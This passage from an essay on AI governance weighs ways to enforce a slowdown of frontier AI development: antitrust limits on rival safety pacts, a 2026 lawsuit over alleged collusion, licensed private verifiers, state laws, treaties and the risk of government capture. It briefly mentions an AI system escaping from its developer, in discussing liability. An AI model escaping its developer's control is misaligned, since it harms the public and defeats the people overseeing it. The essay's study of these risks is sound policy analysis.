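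Giving chipmakers and cloud companies votes in the body could ease Cowen's dilemma a little. They want more customers, so they would resist excluding a careful newcomer, though they would also be slower to exclude a careless one.

Friedman himself regards national defence as the hard case for stateless order. An army protects everyone in its territory, including people who refuse to pay for it. He considered donations, and contracts that bind only if everybody signs, but thought these become harder to arrange as the number of people grows. If no voluntary method were enough, he would keep a tax-funded army rather than submit to a foreign government.

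Stopping a dangerous training run, like national defence, protects everybody at once, but it should be much cheaper than an army, and a few rich companies could pay for it themselves. The harder problem is the use of force, especially against a hold-out backed by a government, a threat for which even Friedman would keep a state.

### When a safety pact is a cartel

American antitrust law exists to stop the kind of collusion that worries Cowen, but it can also prohibit a safety pact. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing and restrictions on output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

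The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output. It says a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint funding of safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

Private enforcers may lose in court even if their aim is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

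Punishing hold-outs adds a second legal risk. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that also sold copies of their designs. The guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings and fined its own members for breaking the boycott. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1941 and called it "an extra-governmental agency". A private body that stopped hold-outs from training AI would need to use most of the same methods.

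On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own.

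The suit cites the executives' public replies to Amodei as evidence of a deal. That evidence looks weak, since American courts generally require more than similar behaviour by rivals. But the suit shows why developers have trouble reassuring one another. Each company can clearly hold back alone without breaking the law, but that gives its rivals little assurance. A binding promise to one another would give them much more, but is much more likely to be illegal.

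Losing such a case could be expensive, because American law triples the damages in private antitrust suits. Suppose 30 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court decides that a slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less. The damages would be $360 million, or $1.08 billion after tripling. This would penalize keeping the norm, so an enforcer would have to outweigh it as well as the gain from cheating.

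Amodei asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Officials were unenthusiastic. Mondaq collected their statements from September:

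- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the big companies from competition.
- Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for work on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.
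- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under the previous administration, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because it is not illegal.
- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing law can already deal with dangerous products.

Companies have some guidance. In 2014 the two agencies announced that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

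None of this settles whether rivals may agree on a pace. Sharing a list of newly discovered weaknesses is like sharing information about cyber threats, but agreeing on when to train or release a model directly concerns output. Guidance describes only what the agencies intend to do, so it can influence a court but would not stop subscribers from suing.

An exemption is therefore easiest to justify for agreements about pace. The argument against it is that companies could use it to protect their profits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption in November. Most opposed one but wanted more guidance, and one pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because doing so would invite agencies to excuse anticompetitive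 agreements for other social goals too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that a slowdown would let unprofitable companies spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. It also compares embedded evaluators to the published rates of 19th-century railways, which let members of a rail cartel see who was secretly charging less. The comparison is fair in that inspection makes any agreement easier to keep, including a bad one. But unlike a discount on rail freight, which helped customers, a skipped safety test might kill them.

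The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of testing and research. If companies want to limit the pace of development, the safest legal route may be to lobby for a law, since American companies can generally campaign together even for rules that would restrict competition. Antitrust law thus gives developers a reason to turn to the state, and may partly explain why they have not tried a binding private pact.

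### Private verifiers with a public licence

A government could instead lend some of its power to private bodies. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods under government oversight.

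In a more recent version, Hadfield and Freedman call these bodies independent verification organisations. The verifiers design and run the tests, and the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that misleads people, loses its independence or falls behind the technology.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme that developers can choose to join. A government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which publishes safety and security standards and each year audits the developers it certifies. A certified developer can't be sued for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate. The commission can close down a private body that ignores violations.

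Ball offers this protection because he thinks lawsuits over misuse are a bad way to make rules for AI. He expects that randomly chosen juries would write the first standards, and that claimants would sue the richest company involved rather than the most blameworthy. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines. Amodei disagrees. He wrote in November that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees. A bill introduced in Ohio takes a position in between. If a licensed verifier has checked a developer, a court would presume that the developer took reasonable care, but the person suing could still prove otherwise.

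A developer will join an opt-in scheme only if the protection from claims over misuse is worth more than the cost of joining. Suppose certification costs $50 million in fees and $300 million in lost time. A developer that expects $500 million in claims will join, but one that expects $200 million will not. A developer that expects to earn an extra $80 billion by shipping first will also stay out.

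The incentive to join is also weakest for the worst disasters. A company worth $20 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 2% of it, so protection from being sued for the rest is worth nothing to it. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers but not a system that escapes from its developer, so joining would give a company no immunity from lawsuits over an escape.

Ball does not claim that private enforcement can reach everyone. He thinks total control of AI development is impossible, and aims for a "modicum of order". That aim is reasonable for fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, but less reassuring if a single frontier developer that refuses to join can cause a worldwide disaster.

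Hadfield and Freedman would deal with hold-outs by letting governments keep unverified systems off the market. The verifier would still be private, but the state would compel developers to comply. A market ban would affect a developer that wants to sell its model, but not one that keeps the model for its own research.

State laws can bind developers that never agreed, but so far they do so only lightly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. However, it lets developers revise their own frameworks, does not require an outside audit, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and will allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Even if detection were certain, a fine of that size would not deter a company that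 could gain $300 million by skipping a test.

### Where the law stops

Developers in other countries can hold out against a national law too. Hobbes saw that his solution, a sovereign, worked only within a country's borders, and he described kings as gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Countries face the same assurance problem among themselves, though there are fewer of them and their weapons are more powerful.

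The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a treaty without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

Inspections can help. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites for 13 years. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and most of the proposed technology for checking AI agreements does not exist yet.

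One argument for starting with domestic law is that the United States has some time to spare if Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, forecasts how much Amodei's proposals would delay AI progress. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, starting in January 2027, the full automation of that research would come about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about 3.5 to 5 months later. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but if they are roughly right, a law requiring this wait would cause a delay shorter than the American lead.

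A government also has some influence over foreign developers. It can restrict the export of advanced chips, as Amodei wants the United States to keep doing, and it can close its market to unsafe systems. But closing the market has the same limits as a boycott. If the countries that closed their markets made up 60% of a $100 billion market, a foreign developer could still earn $40 billion elsewhere, twice the $20 billion cost of the system in the earlier example.

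The case against relying on domestic law depends mostly on how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and that no plausible American lead is that long. On Lifland's forecasts, even the waiting period Amodei proposes would provide only months. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

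Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he wants talks with China, and welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House announced in September. Ball sees no current path to global governance, and doubts that anyone could enforce it without monitoring all uses of AI. An agreement limited to the largest training runs would need far less surveillance. Ball would develop rules at home that other countries could later copy, and thinks private verifiers could work across borders more easily than governments do.

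Countries might also enforce restraint on one another without a world government. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states could deter one another from trying to dominate through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. This would depend on detecting the project in time, and a mistake could start a war.

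If Lifland is right about the time needed, domestic law is necessary but far from enough. If Amodei is right, domestic law might be most of what is needed, provided the lead is real and the time is used for safety. Either way, a country that cannot restrain its own developers has little to offer in a negotiation, which is a good reason to start with domestic law.

### What state enforcement costs

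Established companies can capture a regulator, as critics of Amodei's plan fear. The American Conservative cites the National Recovery Administration, which the US government created in 1933 to let industries write codes of "fair competition". The agency grew partly out of a plan by the president of General Electric, and the Supreme Court struck down its codes in 1935. A safety law based on what today's leading developers already do could protect them in a similar way, and a government that depended on their models for defence might hesitate to punish them.

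Regulators will also make mistakes. Lifland accepts that decisions to block a model will be contested, because the science of measuring risk is still poor. He still supports giving governments that power because he thinks companies have too much at stake to judge themselves. A company can leave a private auditor that makes mistakes, but a government's mistake binds everyone in the country until somebody reverses it.

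A government may also decline to act. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation in favour of self-policing. The administration has used existing law more actively, through an FTC investigation of leading AI companies and a task force studying how liability law applies to them. But those laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened.

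The gravest problem is a state that joins the race. In December 1949 the US government released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state to practise detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind found out in 1986. No competitor or customer could have stopped the release, and the authority responsible for safety at the plant was also racing to build bombs.

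A government that saw AI as a weapon might hold private companies to a strict norm and exempt its own project. If five companies each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the government's project had a 20% chance, the total risk would be about 24%, slightly more than with one cheat among five companies.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated them until Congress tried to separate the two roles in 1974. Congress split up the commission and made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for civilian safety, but nuclear weapons factories stayed outside the NRC's control. An AI law that exempted weapons facilities in the same way could let a regulator inspect every company in the country but not the most dangerous laboratory.
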